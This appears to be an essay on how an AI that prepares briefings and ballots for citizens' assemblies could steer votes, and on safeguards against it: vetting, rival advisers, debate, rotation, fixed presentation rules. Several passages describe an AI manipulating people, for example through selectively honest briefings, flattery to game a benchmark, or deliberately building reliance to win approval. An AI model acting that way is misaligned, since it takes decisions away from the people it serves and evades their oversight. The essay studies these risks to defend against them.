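The AI conversations didn't reduce polarisation the way the polls did. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations. The difference from the travel group fell just short of statistical significance, so it isn't clear that the AI pushed people apart. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 in the polls and hardly changed after the AI conversations.

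Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. A simpler explanation is that nobody in these conversations met an opponent. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the most opposed members of a group moved closer together when they talked to each other, whether or not they had used a chatbot first.

Hewitt and colleagues chose deliberative polls because people can agree that a procedure is fair without agreeing on how opinion ought to change. Participants in these polls are a representative sample who read vetted briefings, question competing experts and hear from people they disagree with. When they change their minds, it is plausibly because they learned something or found a reason convincing.

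The benchmark isn't meant as a training target. An AI can produce the same shift as a deliberative poll by different means, and Hewitt and colleagues note that some influence might be better than a poll's. Training would make the first problem worse, because a model rewarded for matching the polls would learn which way to push on each proposal, and flattery or a misleading statistic might produce the shift faster than a good argument. Its score would rise but no longer be useful as evidence. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time, especially any that would benefit the company that made the model.

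The benchmark can also miss a bias, because a correlation across proposals doesn't change if the AI adds the same amount of support to every one. And a model that matches the polls on 64 proposals could still be far off on the one a city is about to vote on.

A critic would object that deliberative polls are not a neutral standard. Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, quote the judge Richard Posner, who suspected the wider movement for deliberative democracy of being "a power grab by the articulate class". They tested for bias by coding 65 survey statements on which participants in earlier polls had significantly changed their views. Opinions drifted towards cosmopolitan views, which look beyond national borders, and perhaps towards egalitarian and collectivist ones, but did not shift consistently to the left or right.

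The evidence for this drift is weak. The correlation with cosmopolitanism was 0.21, and the sample included only statements on which opinion had moved. The test also doesn't separate bias from learning, since people might become more cosmopolitan because they have learned more about trade. But if the drift is a bias, an AI with the same bias would do well on DeliberationBench.

Other critics argue that discussion can make groups more extreme, which *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* calls group polarisation. The results from the four polls count against this as a general rule. Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts have to choose what goes into the briefings and can't do so from a neutral position. They also had to leave out immigration because the facts had changed since the last poll, so the benchmark needs new polls to stay useful.

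### What measurement misses

Small biases can go undetected and still add up. Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a 1-point shift would take 3,528 groups per arm. But if a city makes 100 evenly matched decisions with a forecast error of 4 points, and the AI shifts each by 1 point, the side it favours would win about 60 of them instead of 50. An auditor who counted the wins would have only about an even chance of noticing the bias. This calculation assumes the decisions are independent, but a resident whose opinion the AI changes before one vote may still hold that opinion at the next.

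Experiments on briefings also can't detect influence over which questions the city asks. If the AI keeps convening assemblies about the flood plain, nobody will measure how residents would have voted on turning the empty offices by the station into flats. DeliberationBench has the same limit, because it measures opinions only on proposals that organisers had already written. A city could study the choice of questions by giving the same year's letters from residents to the AI, a different model and a clerk, then comparing the questions each would put to a vote. This would reveal a topic that only one of them left out, but not one that all three missed.

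A city could test an adviser on 784 assemblies of chatbots in an afternoon, and this would cost less than using real groups, but the results may not match how people deliberate. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that simulated groups agreed more than the human groups they were imitating. According to the paper, simulated transcripts also can't show whether a minority view would survive or who would influence whom. In the flood-plain case, a simulation might fail to reproduce the two downstream residents who refuse to give way, and a real assembly's decision could depend on them. Simulations could still help a city choose which altered briefings to try on real people.

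## Do balanced briefings, rival advisers and randomised presentation work?

Even if a city can't reliably measure a 3-point shift in a vote, it can make such a shift harder to cause. It can have people from both sides vet the briefing, have a second adviser respond to the first, or randomly vary what voters see.

### Who vets the briefing

A balanced briefing is meant to stop an organiser from winning a vote by leaving things out or giving one side more space. Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* explains that organisers of a deliberative poll send participants balanced materials and also publish them. According to Participedia, policy experts from both parties and an advisory committee prepared and vetted the booklet for one American poll.

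According to Stanford University, participants consistently give very high ratings to the materials and to the experts they question. But a reader can't tell whether a booklet omits a survey she has never heard of.

Irish citizens' assemblies rely more on the judgement of a few people. For the assembly on gender equality, which finished in 2021, a seven-member advisory group helped the chair and a team of civil servants plan a balanced programme and choose experts and advocates. Suiter, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Report of the Irish Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality*, found that 94% of members felt they had heard a broad range of opinions, but still suggested that future assemblies might add a bias review group, as an Irish citizens' jury on health had done. Members had some control over the options and agreed more than 35 amendments to the ballot paper in the final weekend,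 but parliament had already set the assembly six detailed tasks.

The chair has a lot of power in this system. *Reflections from the Chair*, by the person who led Ireland's assembly on biodiversity loss, describes the chair as the sole judge of proceedings, with no formal job description beyond parliament's terms of reference. The chair oversees the programme, must ensure that the briefings and experts are impartial, and drafts recommendations with the civil servants for members to revise and vote on. These are most of the powers that the flood-plain AI has before a vote. Members can challenge the chair's decisions, and the biodiversity assembly held a session on the rights of nature only because its members asked for one.

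People also disagree about what makes an advisory group balanced. In 2023, 29 drug reform campaigners complained to the Irish prime minister about the advisory group for an assembly on drugs. The Journal's *Addiction experts, campaigners concerned over 'transparency' of new Citizens' Assembly* (2023) reports their objections, including that one member had campaigned against liberalising drug laws and that nobody in the group was an expert on policing. The assembly replied that the group was diverse and that the chair had sole discretion over its membership. Another member had publicly called for decriminalising drugs for personal use, so one could describe the group as balanced. But one of the critics, who favours decriminalisation himself, thought partisan experts on either side should stay out of it. Someone therefore has to decide whether balance means including partisans from both sides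 or including none.

The Irish Times column *Do Citizens’ Assemblies offer the public a stake or just more liberal groupthink?* (2023) calls the citizens arguably the least influential part of an assembly, because other people choose the experts and divide up the time. That seems too strong for assemblies whose members rewrite the ballot paper, but it fairly describes the first weekend.

For the flood plain, the city could let a builders' association and a wildlife trust each appoint three people, and require both groups to approve the briefing. They would catch most slants against housing or wetland, but might not notice that the briefing ignores the households downstream, since neither group represents them.

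### The Citizens' Initiative Review

The best evidence on briefings for a whole electorate comes from the Citizens' Initiative Review, which Oregon first tried in 2010. A panel of 20 to 24 randomly selected voters spends four or five days on one ballot measure, questioning its supporters, its opponents and independent experts. The panel then writes a single page with its key findings and the best arguments on each side, and the state prints it in the pamphlet sent to every registered voter.

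*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments on 13 of these reviews in five states, with 10,872 voters. Each voter judged whether factual claims about a measure were true. Those who read only the official guide got 44% right, and those who read only the panel's page got 50%. In a partly different set of measures, adding the page to the official guide raised the figure from 49% to about 60%. The average effect was small, at 0.18 standard deviations. Republicans and Democrats learned about equally. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) found slightly smaller gains among ethnic minorities and some income groups.

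The pages can also change votes, but not always where they improve knowledge. Már and Gastil (2021), in *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, surveyed voters in three places before the November 2018 election:

| Measure | Official guide only, for–against | With the panel's page, for–against | Better factual knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing bond, Portland area | 54%–27% | 36%–49% | No |
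| Rent control, California* | 28%–40% | 33%–34% | No |
| Hospital staffing, Massachusetts | Opponents ahead | No significant change | Yes |

*In California, the second group read the panel's page instead of the official guide.

The Portland groups had only about 70 people each, so the true shift could be much smaller, and the California shift narrowly missed statistical significance. But both shifts were towards the side that panellists had come to favour by 12 to 8. The page didn't tell readers about this split. Már and Gastil assumed that the panel's leaning would affect which findings it listed and in what order.

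A page that gives the best arguments for both sides can still reflect its authors' opinion. If voters are evenly divided, a panel of 20 drawn at random will start with a majority of 12 to 8 or more about half the time. This steering has no consistent direction, because each measure gets a new panel, but an AI that briefed every panel could push them all the same way.

In the first review, of a 2010 ballot measure on criminal sentences, the panel opposed the measure by 21 to 3 after hearing about consequences that even its supporters hadn't fully considered, although about 70% of voters supported it that September. Gastil (2017), in *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making*, reports that reading the page doubled the number of voters who at least leaned against the measure, which still passed. Gastil also reports that these readers became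 better informed, but the pooled study found no improvement in readers' knowledge for this measure, the only one of the 13 ballot measures where it found none.

Conversations are harder to vet than printed pages. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One chatbot answered each point with arguments for and against it, another always disagreed, and a third always agreed. Afterwards, 31% of people who used the balanced chatbot had changed their position, compared with 59% for the opposing one and 33% for the agreeing one. Only the difference between the balanced and opposing chatbots was statistically significant.

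The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so some of that 31% may have changed their minds just from thinking about the question. People trusted the agreeing chatbot more than the opposing one, although the opposing one did more to make them reconsider. This suggests that a city shouldn't choose an adviser by asking members which one they trust.

### What a rival adviser adds

A rival adviser can point out what the first left out. If a briefing truthfully states that the river hasn't reached the site since 2004, a rival arguing for the wetland can add that there has been no severe storm since then.

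A rival adviser helps only if it favours a different outcome. Suppose the city's AI favours building and withholds any study showing that the site is unsafe. A rival that favours the wetland will publish any such study it finds, so if it finds half of the withheld studies, members will see half of them. If the rival also favours building, members will see none, however many it finds.

The same is true of advice that nobody can check. In 2001 the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan analysed a decision maker who hears two fully informed experts in turn. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the decision maker does no better hearing both than hearing only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, hearing both always helps. The decision maker still can't learn the whole truth from one statement by each expert, but sometimes can after a further round of rebuttal.

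Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two experts can reveal even more when a decision has several dimensions. Suppose one adviser wants 100 more homes than members would want if they knew the facts, but shares their aims for the wetland. The other wants 10 more hectares of wetland but shares their aims for the homes. Members can use the first adviser's report to set the area of wetland and the second's to set the number of homes. Neither adviser gains by lying, because its report decides only the question on which it shares members' aims. If both advisers want 100 more homes, members can get an honest answer about the wetland but not about the homes.

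These results assume that members know which way each adviser leans and that the advisers don't coordinate. The first assumption roughly holds for a builder and a conservationist, but not for an AI whose leaning is an accident of training.

### AI debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI judges which is right. Results since then have been mixed, as Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In experiments by Khan and colleagues in 2024, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. Where debaters had no such advantage, judges often did about as well by answering directly. Members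 who haven't read the hydrology reports are more like the judges in Khan's experiments.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on factual claims about COVID-19, a topic on which many people already had strong opinions. People judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after a conversation with a single AI adviser arguing for one answer. People who held mainstream beliefs benefited most, though one would most want debate to help those who didn't.

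Carro and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each writing three short statements. Judges chose the correct one of two claims 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be chance.

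The single adviser defended the false claim in half of its runs, so this doesn't show that debate is better than an honest adviser. And 57.6% is only a little better than tossing a coin. Groups of judges reached 65.3% when the researchers combined their answers in a weighted vote. Weaker AI models benefited much less consistently from debate when they were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. A city that wanted to save members' time by having an AI judge the debate would therefore have to test the particular model it planned to use.

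All of these judges faced factual questions with a right answer. Debate could help members with a question such as how often the site floods, but no experiment can score their answers on how many homes a wetland is worth. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, a 2025 paper, used subjective questions, so it looked at how models argued and which arguments persuaded. It found that models tended to prefer defending the position that suited the judge described to them, even over the position they held themselves. If the city let two AI advisers choose sides, both might pick the one that most members already favoured, so the city should assign the sides.

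Assigning sides doesn't make the contest fair, though, because models in the same experiments were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already leaned towards. Suppose two models both lean towards restoring the wetland, and this makes their case for it 3 points more persuasive. If they debate once and then swap sides, restoring gets the extra 3 points both times. Swapping would show whether one model was the better debater, but not that both shared a leaning. Members' ratings might not show it either, because arguments against a model's leaning scored higher for quality in direct comparisons.

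Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because the models had largely similar biases when editing posts and very similar effects on opinion in conversation. Suppose each of three models has a 30% chance of overlooking the survey that matters most. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 2.7% of the time. If a shared weakness makes them all miss it in 20% of cases, and they otherwise err independently often enough to keep each model's total at 30%, all three will miss it about 20% of the time. Adding a hydrologist who disagrees with all three may help more than adding a fourth model.

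People may not like having rival advisers, even when the advisers help them. In the California survey, Már and Gastil found that mentioning advocates for and against the measure slightly lowered trust in citizens' panels.

### Random order and random briefings

Rotating the order of the options is meant to stop any of them from gaining by always coming first. Suppose that in a citywide vote, if order had no effect, 34% would choose to build on the flood plain, 35% to restore it and 31% to leave it alone. Being listed first adds 4 percentage points to an option and takes 2 from each of the others. The city prints three versions of the ballot and gives each to a random third of voters.

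| Listed first | Build | Restore | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Restore | 32% | 39% | 29% |
| Leave alone | 32% | 33% | 35% |
| Average | 34% | 35% | 31% |

Building would have won by 5 points if every ballot had listed it first, but with rotation, restoring wins by 1 point. The rows also show the order effect, since each option does 6 points better when listed first.

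Rotation cancels the effect completely only if every option gains equally from coming first. If coming first added 10 points to support for leaving the land alone, because few people had thought about it, but only 4 to support for each of the others, leaving the land alone would still end up 2 points above its true support under rotation.

Rotation also cannot restore a missing option. Suppose 40% of voters would have chosen a small estate on the high ground, but the AI left it off the list. It would get no votes in any of the three versions, and nothing in the table would look wrong. Only someone who can add options, or at least complain in time, can fix the omission.

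A city can randomise briefings too. In the earlier example, the AI wrote twelve truthful briefings and chose the one that gave houses a 60% chance of winning instead of 45%. If the twelve give chances spread evenly from 45% to 60% and the city draws one by lot, the average chance falls to 52.5%. But an AI that expects the draw could write twelve briefings that all give houses nearly 60%. So the drafts should come from different people or groups, such as the clerk, the builders and the wildlife trust, and every draft should pass the same vetting.

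The city could also give two groups different valid briefings and compare their decisions. In an assembly of 40, this would reveal only a very large effect. Suppose 13 of the 20 members with one briefing vote to build, and 7 of the 20 with the other. If members were evenly divided and the briefings made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in twelve. In a referendum with 60,000 voters, a gap of little more than 1 percentage point would probably be detectable, provided the city counts each group's votes separately.

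The city has to decide beforehand what to do if the two halves of the assembly disagree. It could add their votes together, which averages the effects of the briefings. It could bring the halves together to compare what they have read and vote again. Comparing the briefings would be a good chance to discover an omission, because members would ask why a fact appeared in only one of them. If the city acts only when both halves agree, it favours the default outcome. Whichever rule it picks, some people on the losing side will say that everyone should have read the same thing.

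### Separating preparation from execution

Under separation of roles, the AI that carries out a decision doesn't write the briefing for it. The AI that will build the houses or restore the wetland may score better if members choose houses, so a different AI, or a person, writes the briefing and gets no credit for how the project goes. Oregon divided its reviews in a similar way, with a state commission choosing the measures and an outside organisation running the panels.

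Separation removes a reason to steer, but the second AI may still lean towards houses, especially if it is another copy of the same model. The executing AI also can't stay out of the preparation completely, because it probably knows best how much money and time each option would need. If it says that the wetland would take twelve years and members choose houses, nobody will learn whether the estimate was right. The city can ask for written estimates for every option and have an engineer check them, but it can compare only the chosen option's estimate with what happened. The executing AI could also steer through vague decisions, which it will interpret unless someone else does.

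None of these safeguards covers every point where an AI can steer a vote, so a city would need to combine several, including fixed dates like those discussed for votes on the AI's own powers.

| Point of influence | Safeguard | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options and their order | Members can add options, and the order rotates | Longer lists and several versions of the ballot | Options that nobody thinks of, and unequal order effects |
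| Wording | Both sides approve the question before the vote | Weeks of testing and argument | Slants that neither side notices |
| Information | Outsiders vet the briefing, and a rival searches the same documents | A second adviser and a slower start | Studies that nobody commissioned, and people whom no vetter represents |
| Arguments | The city assigns rival advisers to each side, with a right of reply | More of members' time, and perhaps some trust | Leanings that the rivals share |
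| Timing | The city fixes the date in advance, and residents can force a vote | Some votes fall at a bad moment | Changes made before the vote that narrow the choice |
| All five | One AI prepares the decision and another carries it out | Two systems to buy and check | Cost estimates, vague decisions and leanings common to both |

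## Can deference stay meaningful as AI becomes more capable?

Vetted briefings, rival advisers and fixed dates still leave some choices to whoever prepares a vote. A sceptic would say that these leftover choices are enough for a very capable AI to decide the result honestly:

1. For many decisions, several honest presentations exist, and they lead to different results.
2. A more capable AI is better at predicting which presentation leads to which result.
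3. It has to use one of them.
4. So the result increasingly reflects the AI's choice, even if it never lies.

*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) makes a similar argument about an AI that serves one person. Corrigibility here means roughly being helpful to a user while keeping the user in control. In its example, an ageing billionaire who is dividing his money among his grandnephews asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can influence the will by choosing which photos go on top. A representative selection seems fair. But suppose the billionaire wants to give to charity instead, and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could stress low administrative costs, human health or animal welfare. Each lesson could be honest, and the billionaire has no settled view to guide the valet's choice.

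### How many results can honesty reach?

Sometimes an AI can honestly give two very different answers to the same factual question. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a founder who asks an AI how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that investors will read the answer. Either 90% or 10% would be accurate once announced, because investors would fund her after reading the first and stay away after reading the second. The flood-plain AI could be in this position if members asked whether a restored wetland would survive, because volunteers and donors would read the briefing too. Members might vote to restore the wetland after reading 90%, but would probably vote to build after reading 10%.

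The counting rule can also change which option wins. In an example adapted from Revel and Pénigaud, four of seven voters rank building first, restoring second and leaving the land alone last. Two rank restoring first, leaving it alone second and building last. One ranks leaving it alone first, restoring second and building last. Building wins if only first choices count. But if a first choice earns 2 points and a second choice earns 1, restoring wins by 9 points to 8. An AI that chose the counting rule after seeing the ballots could make either option win and still report the result truthfully.

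Still, many decisions are too lopsided for honest presentation to change. Suppose support across a city's proposals averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If honest presentation can move support by 3 points in either direction, it can change the result of about 16% of decisions. If it can move support by 10 points, it can change about half. Whether the sceptic is right about "many decisions" therefore depends on how far honest presentation alone can move people, which probably varies a lot between questions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) suggests that people with less rigid commitments may respond more to a chatbot's framing. Some participants with firmer views rejected the framing or changed the subject.

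### Does predicting a result amount to choosing it?

Suppose one acceptable briefing would lead the assembly to build houses and another would lead it to restore. An AI that wants houses but can't tell which briefing would lead to them will get houses half the time. If its predictions are right 80% of the time, it will get them 80% of the time. But an AI that ignores its predictions when choosing a briefing will get houses half the time, however accurate those predictions are. So better prediction gives an AI more power over the result, but the AI still needs a reason to use that power.

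Before the draw, even a more capable AI can't fully predict what forty people chosen by lot will decide, because the decision depends partly on who is drawn and who speaks first on Saturday morning. This uncertainty protects better against steering when the AI writes one fixed text than when it answers questions over three weekends, because an AI answering questions can adjust as it goes.

An AI that foresees the result of a briefing has only predicted it if a rule dictates what the briefing says. But if the AI can choose what to say, it knowingly brings about one result when it could have brought about another, and nobody can easily verify that it chose the briefing for its clarity.

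In the comments on *The limits of corrigibility*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed judging an AI by what it is trying to do. A user can ask the AI what it is trying to achieve in a conversation, then check the answer with related questions. An AI that was secretly steering the user would have to tell many elaborate lies to pass, which is a much clearer failure than slanted emphasis. Armstrong replied that a valet manipulating a billionaire could truthfully say he was helping the billionaire write his will.

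Wei Dai, another commenter, raised the harder case of an AI that is fully honest and has no hidden aim, but gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument. Suppose it offers to explain the arguments for and against some view as clearly as it can. The user asks many questions, gets an honest answer to each, and ends up convinced of something wrong. The AI's bias decides the result even though the AI never chose a presentation for its effect on the user.

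Christiano answered that he wanted an AI to help people in the way they want to be helped, and that no adviser can remove the risk of moral error. He also thought it plausible that compulsory schooling, new kinds of work and weaker family ties had done more than AI will to change people's values without their endorsement. That may be true, but those changes were gradual and had no single source, whereas one AI adviser could influence all forty members of an assembly in the month before a vote.

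### A presentation rule fixed beforehand

The AI has to present the options somehow, but someone else can choose how. A city could adopt a presentation rule before anyone knows what the next question will be. The rule might order the options by lot, state every risk both per year and over 30 years, and give the supporters of each option 300 words of their own. An AI with no access to forecasts of the vote could then fill in the rest. The city would have settled how to state the flood risk before anyone knew which figure would help the case for the houses.

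Heitzig works out a strict version of this idea for forecasts that affect what they predict. The AI has to report a range of probabilities that a rule determines in advance. This is meant to remove the AI's choice but not its influence, since people consult an adviser to be influenced.

One such rule starts from the chance of success if the AI said nothing, which is 40% in the start-up example. Announcing 40% would bring about 31%, announcing 31% would bring about 23%, and so on down to 10%, where the forecast comes true. If people react to a range much as they would to the figures inside it, the AI reports "10% to 40%". Another rule includes every self-fulfilling forecast and gives "10% to 90%". Heitzig accepts that choosing between such rules is a real decision. The choice could affect the wetland, because "10% to 40%" is discouraging and "10% to 90%" gives members very little information.

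A fixed rule for presenting options prevents an AI from steering each vote towards its own aim, but the rule itself can favor one side. Suppose presentation can give either side 3 extra points in each of 100 votes forecast to be even, and the forecasts of support have a typical error of 4 points. An AI that always favored the same side would win about 77 of the votes for it. If the AI favored a random side each time, each side would win about 50. Armstrong expected that some similar techniques would only turn an AI's manipulation into a random walk in this way. But a rule that always put costs first might take 3 points from every spending plan, so those plans would lose about 77 of 100 such votes.

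The city would want to correct such a rule, but by then everyone would know which side the correction helped. The city could apply changes only to questions nobody has raised yet.

The city also has to choose one meaning of neutrality to write into the rule, and no rule can cover every dispute about whether a study is sound enough to include. If the AI settles those disputes, it gets some of its discretion back.

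### Good reasons and personal advisers

If members change their minds because a briefing gave them a good reason, such as a corrected flood map, the decision seems to be their own, even if the AI predicted it. This is less convincing when there are good reasons on both sides and the AI chooses which ones members see. To respect members, the AI should influence them only with reasons that still seem good to them after they have heard the best counterarguments.

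Members may not be able to tell whether this has happened. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence* warns that people may mistake arguments a chatbot introduced for their own clarified views. A member who sincerely says she thought the issue through herself may still be repeating the briefing.

Voters could instead ask AI advisers of their own. These advisers would need to be about as capable as the city's and not share its leanings, which is hard to arrange if most people use similar models. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studied a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. On a similarity scale where 1 is the most alike, opinions that agents wrote from their general memory of a user scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same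 phrase.

Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another, and agents with longer profiles of their users were no more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were expressing the models' own views. The comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and users may really have agreed with one another. But it suggests that people would have to tell an adviser what they think about each question, which would take some of the time the adviser was supposed to save.

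### Keeping deference, with rules

One response to the sceptic is to keep procedural deference but forbid the AI to steer in specified ways. Armstrong objects that no list of forbidden methods can be complete. If an AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation, banning lies, threats and slanted information would achieve nothing. The rule would have to compare what people ended up believing with what they ought to believe. An AI that could apply such a rule would already know what people truly value, so it could act on those values without a vote.

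The comparison is even harder for a group if, as Revel and Pénigaud argue, a group has no true will apart from the procedures that express it. But AI's power to persuade is still limited, and its measured effects fade within months. Armstrong thinks weaker forms of corrigibility can serve as "training wheels" while people build something better. A list of forbidden methods therefore seems worth having, as long as the city doesn't assume it will work as well against a much more persuasive AI.

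### An AI that only answers questions

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and only estimates how likely statements are to be true. Each question has one correct probability given the AI's theories of the world, so an ideal version couldn't choose an answer for the effect it would have.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design. The training data records most text as "this person claimed X" rather than as the fact X, so that the system learns to explain what people say without imitating it. Training never rewards the system for what happens after people read its answers. If several forecasts would each be self-fulfilling, separate code chooses between them using written criteria that outsiders can audit. *Joint Scoring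 Rules* (2024) offers another way to remove a forecaster's reason to influence events. It makes two forecasters compete for a fixed total score, so neither gains if an event becomes easier for both to predict.

These designs help with forecasts, but they don't determine which answers go into a briefing. Even if Scientist AI gives the one correct answer to each of a thousand questions about the flood plain, someone has to decide which twelve answers members read. That person could also ask it how members would vote after reading each possible selection. The 2025 paper acknowledges that people could use Scientist AI to write election propaganda, or turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their safety argument, as well as training data engineered to steer people.

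An AI that only gives advice can also gain influence as people get used to following it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this. Let *ε* be the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round, the share becomes

(1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*),

where *η* measures how much the advice builds reliance and *δ* how fast reliance fades. Suppose city officials start by following the AI 20% of the time, with *η* at 0.1 and *δ* at 0.05. After twelve monthly rounds they follow it 60% of the time, and the share eventually levels off at 67%.

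Oberman proves that an AI rewarded for approval will build up reliance on purpose if it gives enough weight to future rewards. In one example, the best strategy builds reliance in sessions of 16 rounds but never in sessions of 15. Inspecting answers one at a time can miss the problem, because an answer can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway. A fixed limit on the AI's influence reduces the harm, and keeping each relationship short removes the incentive. Both measures make the AI less useful, and neither reverses changes the AI has already caused.

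This model covers one person and a worst-case adviser, and it leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own. Scientist AI wouldn't have the incentive, since nobody would train it on approval. But Oberman notes that people's unaided skills can fade through disuse, even without that incentive. Citizens' assemblies have some protection because each one draws new members who arrive without the habit of following the AI, though the officials who run them usually stay.

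### Advice that doesn't bind

Revel and Pénigaud would use AI to help people reflect on what they want, and leave binding decisions to other procedures. Voting is crude, but everyone can see how it works and that each person counts once. Nobody can verify that a language model gave 3,000 statements equal weight, and a model can't take moral responsibility for its summary. They also worry that if people come to regard an AI as superintelligent, nobody will seem qualified to resist its judgement. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* adds that people learn from one another while reaching an agreement, and that this learning helps make the agreement binding. People would miss that learning if an AI produced the agreement for them.

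Even advice that officials are free to ignore becomes binding in practice if they follow the AI's summary every time. Revel and Pénigaud also suggest that people can safely treat the results of open-ended AI tools as a group's own exploration of what it wants, because these tools have no human gatekeepers. That is hard to accept when models shift the texts they edit in consistent directions.

Their view is compatible with procedural deference as long as the AI obeys a ballot count rather than a text it wrote itself. The flood-plain assembly could use an AI to explore its disagreements, then vote on paper.

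### When votes decide less and less

People may lose influence even if no AI manipulates anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that as AI surpasses human experts in one field after another, people will gradually lose influence over the systems that run society. These systems have been responsive to people partly because they depended on people.

Suppose a city makes 200 significant decisions a year and refers 10 of them to assemblies of residents. With AI, it makes 20,000 a year but holds only 10 assemblies, because each one still takes forty people three weekends. The share of decisions that residents make falls from 5% to 0.05%, even though the AI obeys every vote.

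*Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to compete first against teams of humans and AI. If a planning office with AI assistants clears its files faster, other offices will copy it, even if its decisions fit residents' values less well.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, when people who are losing influence may use what remains of it to interrupt that progress. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes the danger seriously but says that it still lacks a clear formal definition, and that people might not notice their loss of influence until they have ceded authority. Both problems make the prediction hard to test. A city could at least publish each year the share of its spending that residents had a real chance to stop.

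### Who chooses the rules of influence?

*Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if AI is reshaping democratic life, it should do so according to democratic principles. Residents could therefore vote on how the AI is allowed to prepare their votes. But someone has to write that question, brief the voters and choose the date, and an AI that did this work could steer this vote like any other. A further vote on how to prepare this one would have the same problem.

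Full disclosure doesn't solve this. Rohin Shah, another researcher who replied to Armstrong, suggested that an AI should ideally tell the user every option it could convince him of and ask which way of convincing him he would endorse. Suppose the flood-plain AI tells members that one briefing will lead them to choose houses and another will lead them to choose the wetland. Members who arrived wanting houses will pick the first briefing. The choice of briefing then becomes a vote on the flood plain, held before members have read either one. It would be better for them to choose a rule for how the AI presents information without seeing forecasts of the rule's effects.

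A city can avoid this circularity by adopting its first rules before it gives the AI any part in preparing votes. These rules don't have to be free of all influence. A clerk who writes the question in 2027 may slant it, but the slant is unlikely to serve whatever an AI might want in 2035. AI can already out-argue skilled debaters, so the city can't adopt the rules before AI becomes persuasive, but it can still keep AI out of the vote that adopts them.

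Rules written that early will need changing. The city could require a two-thirds majority to give the AI more discretion and a simple majority to take discretion away. If the AI can add 3 percentage points of support to any proposal it favors, it can win a simple majority for a change that 48% would otherwise support. To reach two-thirds, it would need nearly 64% to support the change already. However, a bare majority could take away a useful AI's discretion just before a vote that the majority expected to lose. People would also argue about which changes count as giving more discretion.

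Oberman points out that the people in any institution that enforces a limit on AI use AI themselves. The clerk who enforces the city's rules may ask the AI to draft the next amendment. A city could hold one assembly in ten without AI, so that some of its staff still know how to prepare a vote themselves.
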